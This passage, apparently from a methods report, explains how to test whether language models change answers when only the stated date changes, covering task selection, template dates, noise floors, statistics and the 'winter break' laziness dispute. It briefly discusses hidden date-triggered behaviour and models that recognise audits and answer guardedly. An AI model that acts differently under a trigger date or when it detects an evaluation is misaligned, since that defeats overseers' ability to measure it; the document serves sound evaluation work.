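Another part of the study suggests that DeepSeek's ratings were unstable even without an edit. Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each case, which should have made the two prompts identical. The ratings still differed in 11.9% of pairs, with a ratio of 1.00. That 11.9% is probably close to the model's noise floor, the amount of change that appears when the same prompt is run again. Young and Matthews counted all five models as sensitive to gender because they exceeded a 5% threshold set in advance, but that threshold looks much too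 low for DeepSeek. Still, DeepSeek's lopsided changes illustrate the warning in *Instability Floors* (2026) that a rate within the noise floor is uninformative and does not show that there is no effect.

Both swaps also have to use the same set-up. For Gemini 3 Flash, changing the name within a group altered 18.5% of ratings, while changing both name and gender altered 11.7%. The researchers accessed the model through a different service for each test, which may explain why the smaller change had the larger effect.

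Seshadri and colleagues found a similar pattern in four models that rank CVs against job advertisements. Swapping names between groups moved an average of about 32% of the top-ranked CVs out of the top group, for both race and gender. Swaps within a group had very similar effects, although the researchers had matched the names by how often they appear in a large collection of text. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used summaries of CVs to examine which cases change. Of the cases where a name swap had an unusually large effect, 72% to 88% also showed an unusually large change when only the random seed changed.

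The comparison can use a paraphrase instead of another name. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. Their main method matches the share of tokens that the two edits change, since a longer edit would probably have a larger effect. However, they still found a clear gender bias when they applied the comparison to a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

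A date-swap test can use a control edit in the same way. Testers make a harmless change to something other than the date to see how much any small edit moves the output. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' change to the user's stated location served this purpose. Testers who suspect that a model behaves differently from 1 January 2027 onwards can also compare swaps that cross that date with swaps between two dates on the same side of it. If both kinds of swap change equally many answers and the changes show no consistent direction, the test gives no reason to think that 1 January matters.

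This comparison needs several dates on each side. A later audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), used two names for each group, because with only one, an effect of that particular name would look like an effect of the group. Similarly, a tester who compares one Saturday with one Tuesday cannot tell whether a difference comes from the weekend or only from that particular Saturday.

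### Where the analogy breaks down

Fairness tests rest on a moral claim that an attribute must not count, which can hold even when the attribute helps predict the outcome. For example, a law may still forbid an insurer to use sex after the insurer finds that it predicts car accidents. A date-swap test rests on a factual claim that the date is irrelevant to the task. There is no moral objection to using the date, so if even one date changes the right answer to a question, the claim is false for that question and the model has no reason to ignore the date.

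The two kinds of claim overlap in practice. Young and Matthews left out the pregnancy cases for a medical reason, and Demir and colleagues labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether race or gender affects what a correct answer requires. But settling these questions about the task does not complete a fairness test. Yang and colleagues say that their method measures sensitivity but cannot show whether it is appropriate.

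The harm is different too. A small bias against women repeatedly puts the same people at a disadvantage. If a model does slightly worse under November dates, everyone who uses it in November is affected, so the main concern is its reliability.

Fairness tests that state race or sex outright may also produce unusually guarded answers, because models are trained to be careful about both. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, and found that the models nearly always recognised an audit when its purpose was obvious. None of the 36 differences between groups that they had planned to test was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. A date swap is less likely to make models guarded, because many prompts include a date line and changing it does not by itself reveal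 a test.

Fairness testers can draw on law and ethics for a short list of attributes to examine, most with only a few values, but there is no such list for dates. A tester who finds no difference between 10 February and 25 November has learned little about how the model responds to 1 January.

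## When is the date irrelevant to a task?

A date-swap test counts a changed answer against a model only if the new date is not a good reason for the change. The tester therefore has to decide what "irrelevant" means before choosing the tasks. There are three reasonable definitions, and they classify some ordinary requests differently.

### Three definitions

Under the same-answer definition, the date is irrelevant if the correct answer is the same on every date. The same-set definition is stricter and requires the whole set of acceptable answers to stay the same. The no-reason definition also covers the choice between acceptable answers, and requires that a competent person who learned the date would have no reason to answer differently.

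Let A(q, d) be the set of acceptable answers to a request q on date d, and let a be the answer in the tester's key. Then the definitions are:

- Same answer: a is in A(q, d) for every date d.
- Same set: A(q, d) = A(q, d′) for every pair of dates.
- No reason: the sets are equal, and the date gives no reason to prefer one member to another.

The request "Name a city that has hosted the Winter Olympics" meets the same-answer definition but not the same-set definition. Turin hosted the games in 2006, so it is a correct answer on any date when a language model could be in use. Milan first hosted them in February 2026, so it is a wrong answer under a 2025 date and a correct one at the end of 2026. If the key lists Turin, and a model answers Turin under the earlier date and Milan under the later one, a tester who marks against the key will record a flip even though both answers were correct.

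The task "Write a short poem about a garden" meets the same-set definition, because a good poem about frost is acceptable even in July. It does not meet the no-reason definition, because a poet who knows it is December may sensibly choose frost over roses. Writing a function that sorts a list of numbers meets all three definitions. Any function that sorts correctly in February also does so in November, and a programmer has no use for the date when writing it.

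Whether the date is irrelevant to a task also depends on which dates the tester uses. A programmer who is told it is 1941 has good reason to question a request for Python code, because Python appeared fifty years later. With such a date, even the sorting function no longer meets the no-reason definition, and a remark about the date would be sensible. A refusal would still be an error, because it is not an acceptable answer to the request on any date.

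### Matching the definition to the output measure

The tester needs a definition strict enough that a legitimate change in the answer cannot change the measurement.

| What the tester measures | Definition needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen, or a final number | Same answer, if exactly one answer is correct | The correct answer is then the whole acceptable set |
| Unit tests passed, instructions followed, or refusals | Same set | Many different answers can pass |
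| Wording, length, topic, choice of library, or a judge's preference | No reason | The measure can change when one acceptable answer replaces another |

In every model Zahran and colleagues tested, the text of the final answer changed at least four times as often as its correctness. A tester who measures wording therefore has many more changes to explain, and needs to be surer that the date did not justify them. For example, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored translations by their overlap with a reference text, so replacing one good translation with another can alter the score. The comparison is still fair for most texts, because translating them does not require knowing today's date.

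The same-set definition, on which the term "date-irrelevant task" is based, is the best default. Most tests measure correctness, and people can usually agree on whether an answer is acceptable. They agree less often on what counts as a reason to prefer one good answer to another. Requiring the no-reason definition for every test would also exclude much of what people ask chatbots to write. But a tester looking for trigger-like dependence in tone or wording needs the no-reason definition, because wintry poems in December are not evidence of a hidden trigger.

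### Coding tasks

A request for the latest version of a library depends on the date under every definition. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports six conversations in which users made such requests, including one to "Migrate ths code to the latest openai api". In three of the six, the model mentioned its training cutoff but still made suggestions.

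A licence header usually contains a copyright year, so a complete source file may need different text in 2025 and 2026. The tester can supply the year in the prompt or replace the header with a placeholder before comparing the programs.

Functions that handle dates need closer reading. A function that counts the days between two dates supplied as input does not depend on today's date. A function that returns someone's current age should read the computer's clock when it runs, so the correct code is the same on any date, but a unit test that expects the answer 35 will fail from the person's next birthday. A function that expands two-digit years must treat "27" as either 1927 or 2027, and a programmer may reasonably choose based on today's date. Leaving out date-handling functions is simplest unless the specification settles all such choices.

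### How a date can legitimately change code

A date can also affect code by changing which software version the model assumes. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, has a function that estimates the area under a curve. Version 2.0, released in June 2024, introduced the name `trapezoid` for this function, which earlier versions have only as `trapz`.

Suppose that a prompt asks for such a calculation without naming a version. With January 2024 as the stated date, the model writes `trapz`, and with January 2026 it writes `trapezoid`. Both choices are sensible. But if the tester's computer has NumPy 1.26, the program with `trapezoid` crashes, and the tester records a flip that is not the model's fault. The influence runs as follows:

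stated date → assumed software version → code → unit test result

It is unclear whether models use the date in this way, because no published experiment seems to have varied the stated date and recorded which library versions the model chose. There is good evidence about the versions models choose by default. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside each imported library. For each model, the median release date of the chosen versions was between 9 and 31 months before its training cutoff. Qwen3.5, whose cutoff is January 2026 by its own account, had a median release date of June 2023. Across all the models, 43% of the version numbers for NumPy were 1.24.3.

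Wang and colleagues think that models mostly choose older versions because those appear more often in the training text. If so, moving the stated date by a few months may have little effect on which version a model chooses. But the researchers did not test this, and a larger change in the date could still affect the choice.

Even when old and new interfaces both work, the choice between them can affect the test's result. In an example from *RustEvo^2* (2025), a benchmark for the Rust programming language, a model solved a task in an older style that bypasses some of Rust's safety checks. When the prompt described a newer function, the model used it and wrote shorter, safer code. Both programs work, so both would pass unit tests, but a judge of code quality would probably rate them differently.

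The tester can block this route by fixing the versions in the prompt, as in "Use Python 3.12 and NumPy 1.26.4, and import no other libraries", and then running the code with those versions. An answer that uses `trapezoid` is then wrong on every date. The prompt should name specific versions because general instructions may not work. Wang and colleagues found that telling the models to avoid versions with known security flaws made little difference. When they listed a version for each library, the share of chosen versions with a known flaw fell from 33–46% to 10–22%, depending on the model. Some of the remaining flaws were in libraries that the models had added themselves, which is a good reason to forbid other imports.

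Naming a version does not ensure that the code suits it, because models can evidently copy a version number without knowing what changed in that version. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba to fill in missing calls to NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch functions in real code. Describing the required function without naming it raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, but adding the version number brought no measurable further gain.

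Specifying the same NumPy version for both dates is still useful because it gives the tester one standard of correctness, even if the model doesn't get better at meeting it. If the model still writes `trapz` under one date and `trapezoid` under the other, the tester can count the difference as an error. A tester who doesn't want to measure the model's knowledge of NumPy can include the relevant documentation in both prompts.

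### Arithmetic and estimates

The current date is irrelevant to an arithmetic problem unless the problem depends on the present, for example through someone's age or a phrase such as "this year". A problem can mention a year without depending on the current date. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of questions whose answers change over time, separates questions that state their own time, such as who was the US president in 2023, from questions about the present. Similarly, if Ana was born in 1990, she turned 20 in 2010 whatever the date is now, but the answer to "How old does Ana turn this year?" changes every January.

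Estimates raise a different problem, because the digits in the date might pull the model's guess towards them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) reports that irrelevant numbers can shift a model's judgement. The study gave Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions in which one option was correct and another matched an irrelevant number in the prompt, and measured how strongly the model favoured the correct option over the matching one.

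A date line would not necessarily have the same effect. In one of the set-ups in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), the model is first asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then asked to estimate the number. The model has to compare the quantity with the anchor before it gives an estimate, whereas a date line requires no comparison. The paper's other set-up, which places an irrelevant numerical statement in the prompt, is closer to a date swap.

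If a model guessed about 2,025 fjords because the year was 2025, the date would still be irrelevant to the question. A date-swap test should find this kind of error, so estimates of fixed quantities belong in the test. To look for anchoring, the tester could choose questions with small numbers as answers, give the date as 3 March in one prompt and 28 March in the other, and check whether the estimates tend to be higher with the later date. Estimates of prices or populations should be excluded because the true values change over time.

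### Rewriting, greetings and poems

Rewriting a paragraph about photosynthesis for clarity is date-irrelevant under all three definitions. Other writing tasks can depend on the date. "Merry Christmas" is a good opening for a greeting card in December but not in July, so an open request for a greeting doesn't meet even the same-set definition. A formal letter usually has the date at the top. These cases are like asymmetric counterfactuals, where a change in the input justifies a change in the output.

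The tester can keep many of these tasks by writing the missing choice into the prompt. "Write a birthday greeting" makes a Christmas greeting unlikely, and "Write a poem about a garden in autumn" fixes the season. The tester can also measure something that the season should not affect, such as whether a sonnet has fourteen lines. Research on prompts with several dates suggests that telling the model to ignore the date may not work.

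### When one date matters and another does not

On some tasks, a stated date ought to change the answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many provinces and wards, so the right name for a place depends on when someone asks. When the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, 80% to 100% of each model's answers about a set of merged wards gave only the old information. Without a date in the system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 6% of its answers. A date-swap test would wrongly count this change as a fault.

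Models also tended to ignore the current date when it mattered. In one comparison of eight models with their reasoning modes off, every model gave fewer outdated answers when the question said "as of" a date than when the system prompt gave today's date. For GPT-6 the difference was 74 percentage points. A tester therefore cannot tell whether a date is relevant by checking whether the models' answers change, because a model may overlook a date it should have used.

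A prompt can also contain several dates, only some of which should affect the answer. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page and asked a question about a particular day. Each version had a revision timestamp, which shows when the text was last changed, and a collection date, which shows when a program downloaded it. The answer should depend on the day asked about and the revision timestamps, but not on the collection dates, since downloading an old page does not update it.

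One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The page version from August 2024 listed the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the one from 8 July 2025 listed the Boston Bruins, so the answer was the Bruins. The researchers gave one version a collection date of 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped the two dates without changing anything else in the prompt.

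Over 595 pages, all five open models in this part of the study were less accurate, by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points, when the older version had the collection date that matched the question. The accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, mostly because it gave the outdated answer. Swaps between dates far from the question date had much smaller effects.

If a live page has no revision timestamp, it is reasonable to assume that a copy collected on 16 July shows what was current on 16 July. The prompts in this test gave the revision timestamps, so the collection date should not have mattered. Yet on a separate set of 128 pages, the losses remained at 42.2 to 57.8 points even when Oh and colleagues explained that both texts were archived revisions. Losses were still 37.9 to 50.8 points when the models were told not to choose by collection date. Letting one model,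 Qwen3.5, reason before answering reduced its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points, and two commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed only small effects.

The study is in effect a date-swap test on questions that depend on time. It is valid because the researchers changed only a date that should not matter, given the other dates in the prompt. If they had changed the question date to 1 September 2024, the right answer would have been the Blue Jackets. A tester whose prompts contain files, search results or records should therefore decide which date fields are irrelevant to the task and swap only those.

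### Screening a large set of items

Testers can't examine every question in a large benchmark this closely, so they need a faster method. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss whether the answer to each item in their datasets depended on the current date or time. It classified none of the 28,897 items as time-dependent.

The result makes it unlikely that the datasets contain many items that are obviously about the present. It does not show that they contain none, because the paper reports no human check and no measure of how many date-dependent items gpt-oss would miss. If a set has N items, a share p of them depends on the date, and the screener catches a share r of those, the expected number of correct detections is

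N × p × r

A result of zero could mean that p, r, or both are tiny. The model used for screening was also one of the nine in the experiment, so any blind spot it has about dates could affect both the screening and the results.

Human reviewers got a different result for MMLU, the largest of the datasets. Annotators for *Global MMLU* (2024) judged that 2.4% of the questions they reviewed depend on knowledge that changes with time. At that rate, the full set of 14,042 would contain about 340 such questions, and a screener that caught only half of them would have flagged about 170. Different criteria may explain part of the difference, since an answer can change over decades without depending on which day of 2024 the prompt states. The dates in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' main experiment all fell within 2024, and those in a smaller test of GPT-5.1 fell within one week of December 2025, so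 such slow changes probably had little effect on the results. They would matter more in a test that compared 2024 with 2027.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked their screener against human judgement. They asked the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 three times whether each question was time-sensitive and took the majority answer. On 150 questions labelled by three experts, this method found all the time-sensitive ones and was right 90% of the time overall. The share of questions it classified as time-sensitive ranged from 2% in the trivia collection TriviaQA to 20% in TruthfulQA. This suggests that screening other benchmarks would not necessarily find zero time-sensitive questions, though factual questions are more likely to go out of date than algebra.

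Even this check has weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues chose the number of votes and the temperature based on accuracy, apparently on the same labelled questions, so the method may do worse on new ones. Three votes from one model are also likely to share the same mistakes. Finally, they told the model to classify a question as not time-sensitive if it was open-ended or had no specific factual answer. That suited their study of factual questions, but in a date-swap test it would classify every greeting and poem as not time-sensitive, whether or not the date mattered.

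Several raters are better than one, especially if they include people and models from different developers. For the human check in *How often do Answers Change?* (2026), three annotators independently labelled each of 240 questions, and the researchers took the majority label. A date-swap tester should be stricter and remove any item that any rater flags as date-dependent. If three raters each independently miss 20% of date-dependent items, a majority vote misses about 10% of them, but removing every flagged item misses only 0.8%. Real raters tend to overlook the same things, so the true figure would be higher than 0.8%. The stricter rule also discards some good items, but this matters little when a benchmark has thousands.

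The tester can measure the raters' misses directly by planting date-dependent items. For example, the tester could make small edits to 60 ordinary problems, such as changing "in 2010" to "this year", and mix them with the others without telling the raters. If the raters catch 54, they have missed 10%. If they have also correctly flagged 40 genuine items, about four more probably remain, because 40 × 0.1 / 0.9 is 4.4. This works only if the planted items are as hard to spot as the genuine ones. Even a perfect score on 60 would show only that the miss rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

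If a rater is a language model, its judgement could change from one day to the next. To prevent this, the tester should fix the date in the rater's prompt, as for a judge, and specify which range of dates to consider.

### The procedure applied to six prompts

A tester can combine these checks in four steps:

1. Write down the output measure and the earliest and latest dates in the test.
2. Look for anything in the prompt that refers to the present or leaves open a choice that could depend on it, such as an age, a season or a software version.
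3. Have several raters apply the definition that the measure needs, with planted items mixed in.
4. If anyone finds a way for the date to matter, close it by rewriting the prompt and screen the item again, or drop the item.

Here is how six prompts fare in a test with dates from January 2024 to December 2026:

| Prompt | Output measure | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function that sorts a list of integers without importing anything. | Unit tests passed | Keep |
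| How many days are there in February? | Final number | Add "in 2025", because 2024 was a leap year |
| Use NumPy to estimate the area under this curve. | Unit tests passed | Name the NumPy version and run the code with it |
| Estimate the number of fjords in Norway. | The estimate | Keep, and treat a pull towards digits in the date as an error |
| Rewrite this more clearly: "The office will close this Friday." | Judge's rating of clarity | Replace "this Friday" with a full date |
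| Write a four-line poem about a garden. | Number of lines | Keep |

The office notice looks like a plain rewriting task, so it is easy to miss that it depends on the date. With 10 February 2025 as the stated date, a careful editor might change "this Friday" to "Friday 14 February", which would be wrong if the stated date were a week later. The question about February would be safe as it stands if the test used only dates in 2025 and 2026. The poem is safe only because the tester counts its lines. If the tester compared its wording or asked a judge which poem was better, the prompt would need to name a season.

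## How should the pairs of prompts be built and run?

After choosing tasks where the date should not matter, a tester still has to pick the dates, write the prompts and decide how often to run each one. A widely reported test of GPT-4 Turbo from December 2023 shows how much the results depend on these choices.

### The "winter break" test

In late 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving short answers or leaving tasks unfinished. OpenAI said it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December, and so wrote less when its prompt contained a December date.

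Rob Lynch tested this idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task with two system prompts, one dated May and the other December. In the results quoted by Willison (2023), the 477 completions for May averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 for December averaged 4,086, about 5% fewer. A t-test, which compares two means, gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the t-test was invalid because completion lengths are not normally distributed. He found no significant difference with a more suitable test, according to *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023). In a post quoted by Science Times (2023), Arawjo says he still can't reproduce the result "at N=240", but he doesn't say whether that means 240 completions per month or in total. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a smaller attempt, possibly an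 earlier one by Arawjo, with 80 completions per month and p ≈ 0.089.

A little arithmetic helps to judge the dispute. With n completions in each group, the t statistic gives the standardized difference d, which is the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation of the lengths:

d = t × √(2/n)

Lynch's p-value corresponds to a t of about 5.2, so Cohen's d is about 0.34 and the standard deviation is about 630 characters. If the true difference were that large, a repeat with 80 completions per month would reach p < 0.05 only about 56% of the time, so failing to reach it is very weak evidence against Lynch's result. If the difference was in the same direction, a p-value of 0.089 implies a d of about 0.27, close to Lynch's 0.34.

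The larger attempt counts for more because it would have detected Lynch's difference about 96% of the time with 240 completions per month, or 74% with 120. But first results often overstate an effect, so there could still be a real difference smaller than the one Lynch found. TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* mentions one successful reproduction, and CIO Dive reports that some users had trouble reproducing the result.

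The objection about normality matters little here because a t-test compares means, and the mean of 477 lengths is close to normally distributed even if the lengths themselves are not, unless a few of them are enormous. A tester who is still worried can use a permutation test, which does not assume normality. The tester shuffles the May and December labels among the 954 completions many times and counts how often the gap between the two mean lengths is at least 212 characters.

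The difference was small, and Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that it could be due to chance, but chance is a poor explanation for a p-value this low. The better reasons for doubt are that Lynch used only one task and that length is a poor measure of laziness. TechRadar reported the 5% difference as a loss of productivity, but a shorter program may just have fewer comments. Running each program against unit tests, or counting the programs with unfinished parts, would have more closely measured what users were complaining about.

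### Many prompts

Running one prompt 477 times gives a precise answer about that prompt. To say anything about coding tasks in general, the tester needs many prompts, because the effect of the date may differ from one to the next. The standard error (SE) of the average effect is given by

SE² = τ²/k + 2σ²/(km)

Here k is the number of prompts and m is the number of completions per prompt under each date. σ is the standard deviation of repeated completions of one prompt, and τ is the standard deviation of the date's true effect across prompts.

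Suppose the standard deviation of length among completions of the same prompt (σ) is 630 characters, as in Lynch's test, and the standard deviation of the date's effect across prompts (τ) is 200. With one prompt and 477 completions per date, the standard error is about 204 characters, so a gap of 212 is almost no evidence about other tasks. More completions of that prompt can't bring the standard error below τ. With 159 prompts and three completions of each per date, the total number of completions is the same, but the standard error falls to about 44.

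### Several dates

A claim about December also needs several December dates, just as a fairness audit needs several names for each group.

A permutation test needs at least four dates per month to reach a two-sided 5% threshold. If the month makes no difference, the real division of the dates is no more likely to produce a large gap than any other division into two equal groups. Eight dates can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, counting which group is labeled "May". If the real division gives the largest gap, the two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With three dates per month there are only 20 divisions, so the p-value can't go below 0.1, however many prompts the tester runs.

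A tester who has no particular month in mind can draw dates at random. Zahran and colleagues used a baseline date and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026, keeping the same eight for every model and benchmark. Nine dates make 36 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each date appears in eight of them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran every day of 2024, which requires no sampling but takes many more runs.

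A tester who searches for the worst date should measure its effect on new questions, because the date may have done badly on the first set by luck. For each model and benchmark, Zahran and colleagues used 32 prompts to search for dates, 32 to choose among them, and another 96 to measure the loss.

### Changing only the date

The two dates should have the same format and the same number of tokens. An extra token moves everything after it by one position, which adds a second difference between the prompts. This can happen when one prompt has "9 May" and the other has "10 December". Zahran and colleagues used only days 10 to 28 for their random dates, because these all have two digits and exist in every month. The tester should still count the tokens, because a tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) may split one month's name and not another's.

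The date should also appear in the same place in both prompts, preferably where the model's own template puts it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only one format and one position, and say the effect of others remains to be explored. The dates should be plausible, because a model may question a date such as 1941.

Everything outside the prompt should stay fixed too, including the software. In a pilot with Llama 3.2, Zahran and colleagues found that upgrading Transformers, the library that runs the model, changed 10 of 32 responses, and increasing the batch size from 1 to 4 changed 28. Each batch should also contain the same prompts under every date, since the order in which a computer groups them can affect the answers.

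With a hosted model, the tester should request a dated version, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, because the company can redirect a general name to a new model. Chat websites often don't offer this choice. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports on putting the same questions to Claude Sonnet 5 through a chat interface over many days. On some days the model gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its comments averaged 82.5 characters instead of 71. The researchers concluded that the company had probably served a different model or configuration under the same name.

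That difference is about 16%, three times the size of Lynch's. If a tester had run one date on the August days and the other on the January days, the date would have appeared to have a large effect. A tester can avoid this by running each prompt under all the dates, in random order, before going on to the next prompt. Any change in the service then affects all the dates about equally.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could not do this when they tested GPT-5.1, because OpenAI's servers supplied the date. They had to wait for each day from 3 to 9 December 2025 to arrive. They ran every benchmark twice a day and got identical scores within each day, so random variation is unlikely to explain the differences between days. But they could not separate the effect of the date from that of anything else OpenAI might have changed overnight. Their tests of open models do not have this problem, because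 they wrote the date themselves.

### Repeated runs and control edits

If an open model with greedy decoding gives identical answers in two runs with the same date, the noise floor for that set-up is zero. If the answers differ, the tester should look for an uncontrolled setting before comparing dates.

Under sampling, random flips can hide an effect of the date. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p under one date and q under another. A single run under each date will disagree about correctness with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs under the same date will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the date. Subtracting the average of these two from the first figure leaves

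(p − q)²

If a model is right 90% of the time with one date and 80% of the time with the other, two single runs disagree 26% of the time across dates and, on average, 25% of the time within a date. The ten-point change in accuracy adds only one percentage point to the flip rate. A tester who needs sampling should therefore compare proportions over many runs, as in statistical metamorphic testing. Greedy decoding is much better for finding individual flips.

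Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reordered the answer options as one of their control edits, and this moved Llama 3.1's accuracy on MMLU about as much as changing the date did. But reordering the options changes the question itself, so it is not a close match for a date swap.

A closer control would change about as many tokens as the date swap does, in a place next to the date. For example, the tester could put "Request number: 48213067" under the date line in every prompt. One comparison then changes only the date, and the other changes only four digits of the number. The extra line makes the prompt slightly less like what ordinary users send, so some prompts are worth checking without it.

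### The text the model actually receives

The date a tester writes may not be the only one in the prompt. If the tester puts "Today is 10 February 2025" in a system message for Llama 3.2, the chat template still adds the computer's date above it, so the model receives two conflicting dates. If its answers stay the same when the tester changes the written date, the model may have used the computer's date instead.

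The templates for Mistral Small and IBM's Granite drop their date when the tester supplies a system message. The template for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 drops its date if the system message contains "/system_override". The Llama templates accept a date through the `date_string` setting. Where such a setting exists, it is the simplest way to control the date. Otherwise the tester can replace the system prompt or edit the template.

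Even specialists can get template details wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe Llama 3.1's template as inserting the current date, but by default it inserts a fixed one. With an open model, the tester can check by printing the rendered prompt, which is the complete text the template produces. A text comparison of the two rendered prompts in a pair should show that only the date differs.

With a hosted model, the tester can't see the whole prompt, which may include a date added by the provider. Asking for the current date in a separate request is a useful check, and it exposed the conflict in GPT-5 mini that a developer reported on OpenAI's forum. A correct reply does not prove that there is no second date, since the model may have used the tester's date. It is therefore sensible to run the whole test within one calendar day, in the provider's time zone if known, so that any hidden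 date stays the same. The tester should report the result as applying to prompts that may contain conflicting dates.

### What evaluation tools and papers record

On 28 August 2026, Zahran and colleagues checked the source code of eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards. For each, they found where it applies the chat template or leaves this to a provider, looked for any date it passes on, and traced what it saves. None of the eleven fixes the template's date by default, though lm-evaluation-harness will pass on a date if the user supplies one.

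None of them records the date as a separate field in its results, and only four save the rendered prompt. lm-evaluation-harness saves it only if the user turns that option on. Stanford's HELM and Hugging Face's lighteval keep it in a cache of past requests, and lighteval can also save it with the results. The Open LLM Leaderboard stores it in files with restricted access.

The time of a run does not reliably show which date the prompt contained. The leaderboard tested Llama 3.2 on 27 September 2024, but its saved prompts contain 26 July 2024, the template's fallback date. OpenAI's simple-evals writes 1 April 2024 into two of its prompts. If the provider also adds the current date, the model receives both dates.

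Zahran and colleagues checked the reporting in 16 papers. They started with 69 major-conference papers that name Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 or gpt-oss in the title or abstract, then kept the 16 whose researchers had run one of these models themselves and applied a template that inserts the current date.

| Detail of the experiment | Papers that state it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Type of graphics processor | 13 |
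| Temperature or greedy decoding | 10 |
| Limit on output length | 7 |
| Value of the random seed | 2 |
| Version of a software library | 2 |
| Date in the prompt | 0 |

Three of the projects set a fixed date in their published code, such as 17 April 2025, but don't mention it in their papers. Another specifies an old version of Transformers, with which Llama 3.2 falls back to 26 July 2024. None of the 16 projects published its rendered prompts. The sample is too small and covers too few models to show how often papers across the field leave out the date, but it gives little sign that researchers regard the date as a setting.

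For ordinary benchmarks, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template where possible, and otherwise fixing and reporting it. In their tests on multiple-choice questions, accuracy without a date always fell within the range they saw with dates across 2024. Zahran and colleagues instead recommend fixing the date, logging it with every result, and reporting it beside the seed. Removing the date is simpler, but a hosted service may not allow it, and the resulting prompt differs from the one users normally send. Fixing the date makes a result repeatable, but the score still depends on which date the tester chose.

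### The procedure

The full procedure for a date-swap test is as follows:

1. Before running anything, write down the output measure, the dates, the comparisons and the equivalence margin.
2. Choose many date-irrelevant prompts. Draw plausible dates at random or, for a claim about a particular period, use at least four dates inside it and four outside.
3. Render every prompt under every date. Check that only the date differs, that the number of tokens is the same, and that no second date appears.
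4. Fix the model version, software, hardware, decoding settings, batch size and grouping of prompts.
5. Run part of the test twice under one date. If the answers differ, find the cause or plan enough repeats to measure the noise floor.
6. Prepare control edits that change about as many tokens as the date swap, in nearly the same place.
7. Run the dates, repeats and control edits in random order within each prompt or batch.
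8. Score the answers without knowing which date produced them. If the judge is a language model, give it the same date every time.
9. Compare the date swaps with the repeats and control edits. Average the results for each prompt first, so that 50 completions of one prompt don't count as 50 separate tasks.

Lynch could have followed this procedure for about the cost of his own test, which the Ximalaya team puts at about $28. Running four May dates, four December dates, two repeats and two control edits for each of 80 coding tasks takes 960 completions, compared with his 954. On the earlier assumptions about σ and τ, and ignoring variation among dates in the same month, the standard error of the difference between the months would be about 54 characters. A true average gap of 212 characters would be nearly four times the standard error.

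The tester should log these fields for every completion:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and type of run | task 37, second repeat |
| Stated date, exactly as written | 2025-02-10 |
| Who or what supplied the date | tester, through `date_string` |
| Complete rendered prompt | full text, or the messages sent if the provider hides the rest |
| Time of the request, with time zone | 2026-10-07 14:32 UTC |
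| Model and template version | exact version name or file identifier |
| Software, hardware and numerical precision | Transformers 4.55.0, A100, 16-bit |
| Decoding settings | greedy, at most 4,096 new tokens |
| Batch size and position in the batch | 32, position 5 |
| Complete output and score | full text, correct |
| Reason the output ended | finished, or reached the token limit |

The last field matters most for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Zahran and colleagues used 96 prompts from IFEval, a test of following instructions. At the baseline date, gpt-oss gave no final answer to 28 of them, which they counted as wrong. If another date makes a model run out of space more often, its score will fall even if the answers it finishes are just as good.

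## How much do answers change when only the date changes?

Changing only the date usually moves a model's total score by no more than a few percentage points, but it can change the result on a much larger share of questions. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how total scores vary over a year of dates, and Zahran and colleagues counted how often results flipped between pairs of dates. Research on other small changes, including irrelevant text, helps show whether the effect of dates is unusual.

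### Scores across every date in 2024

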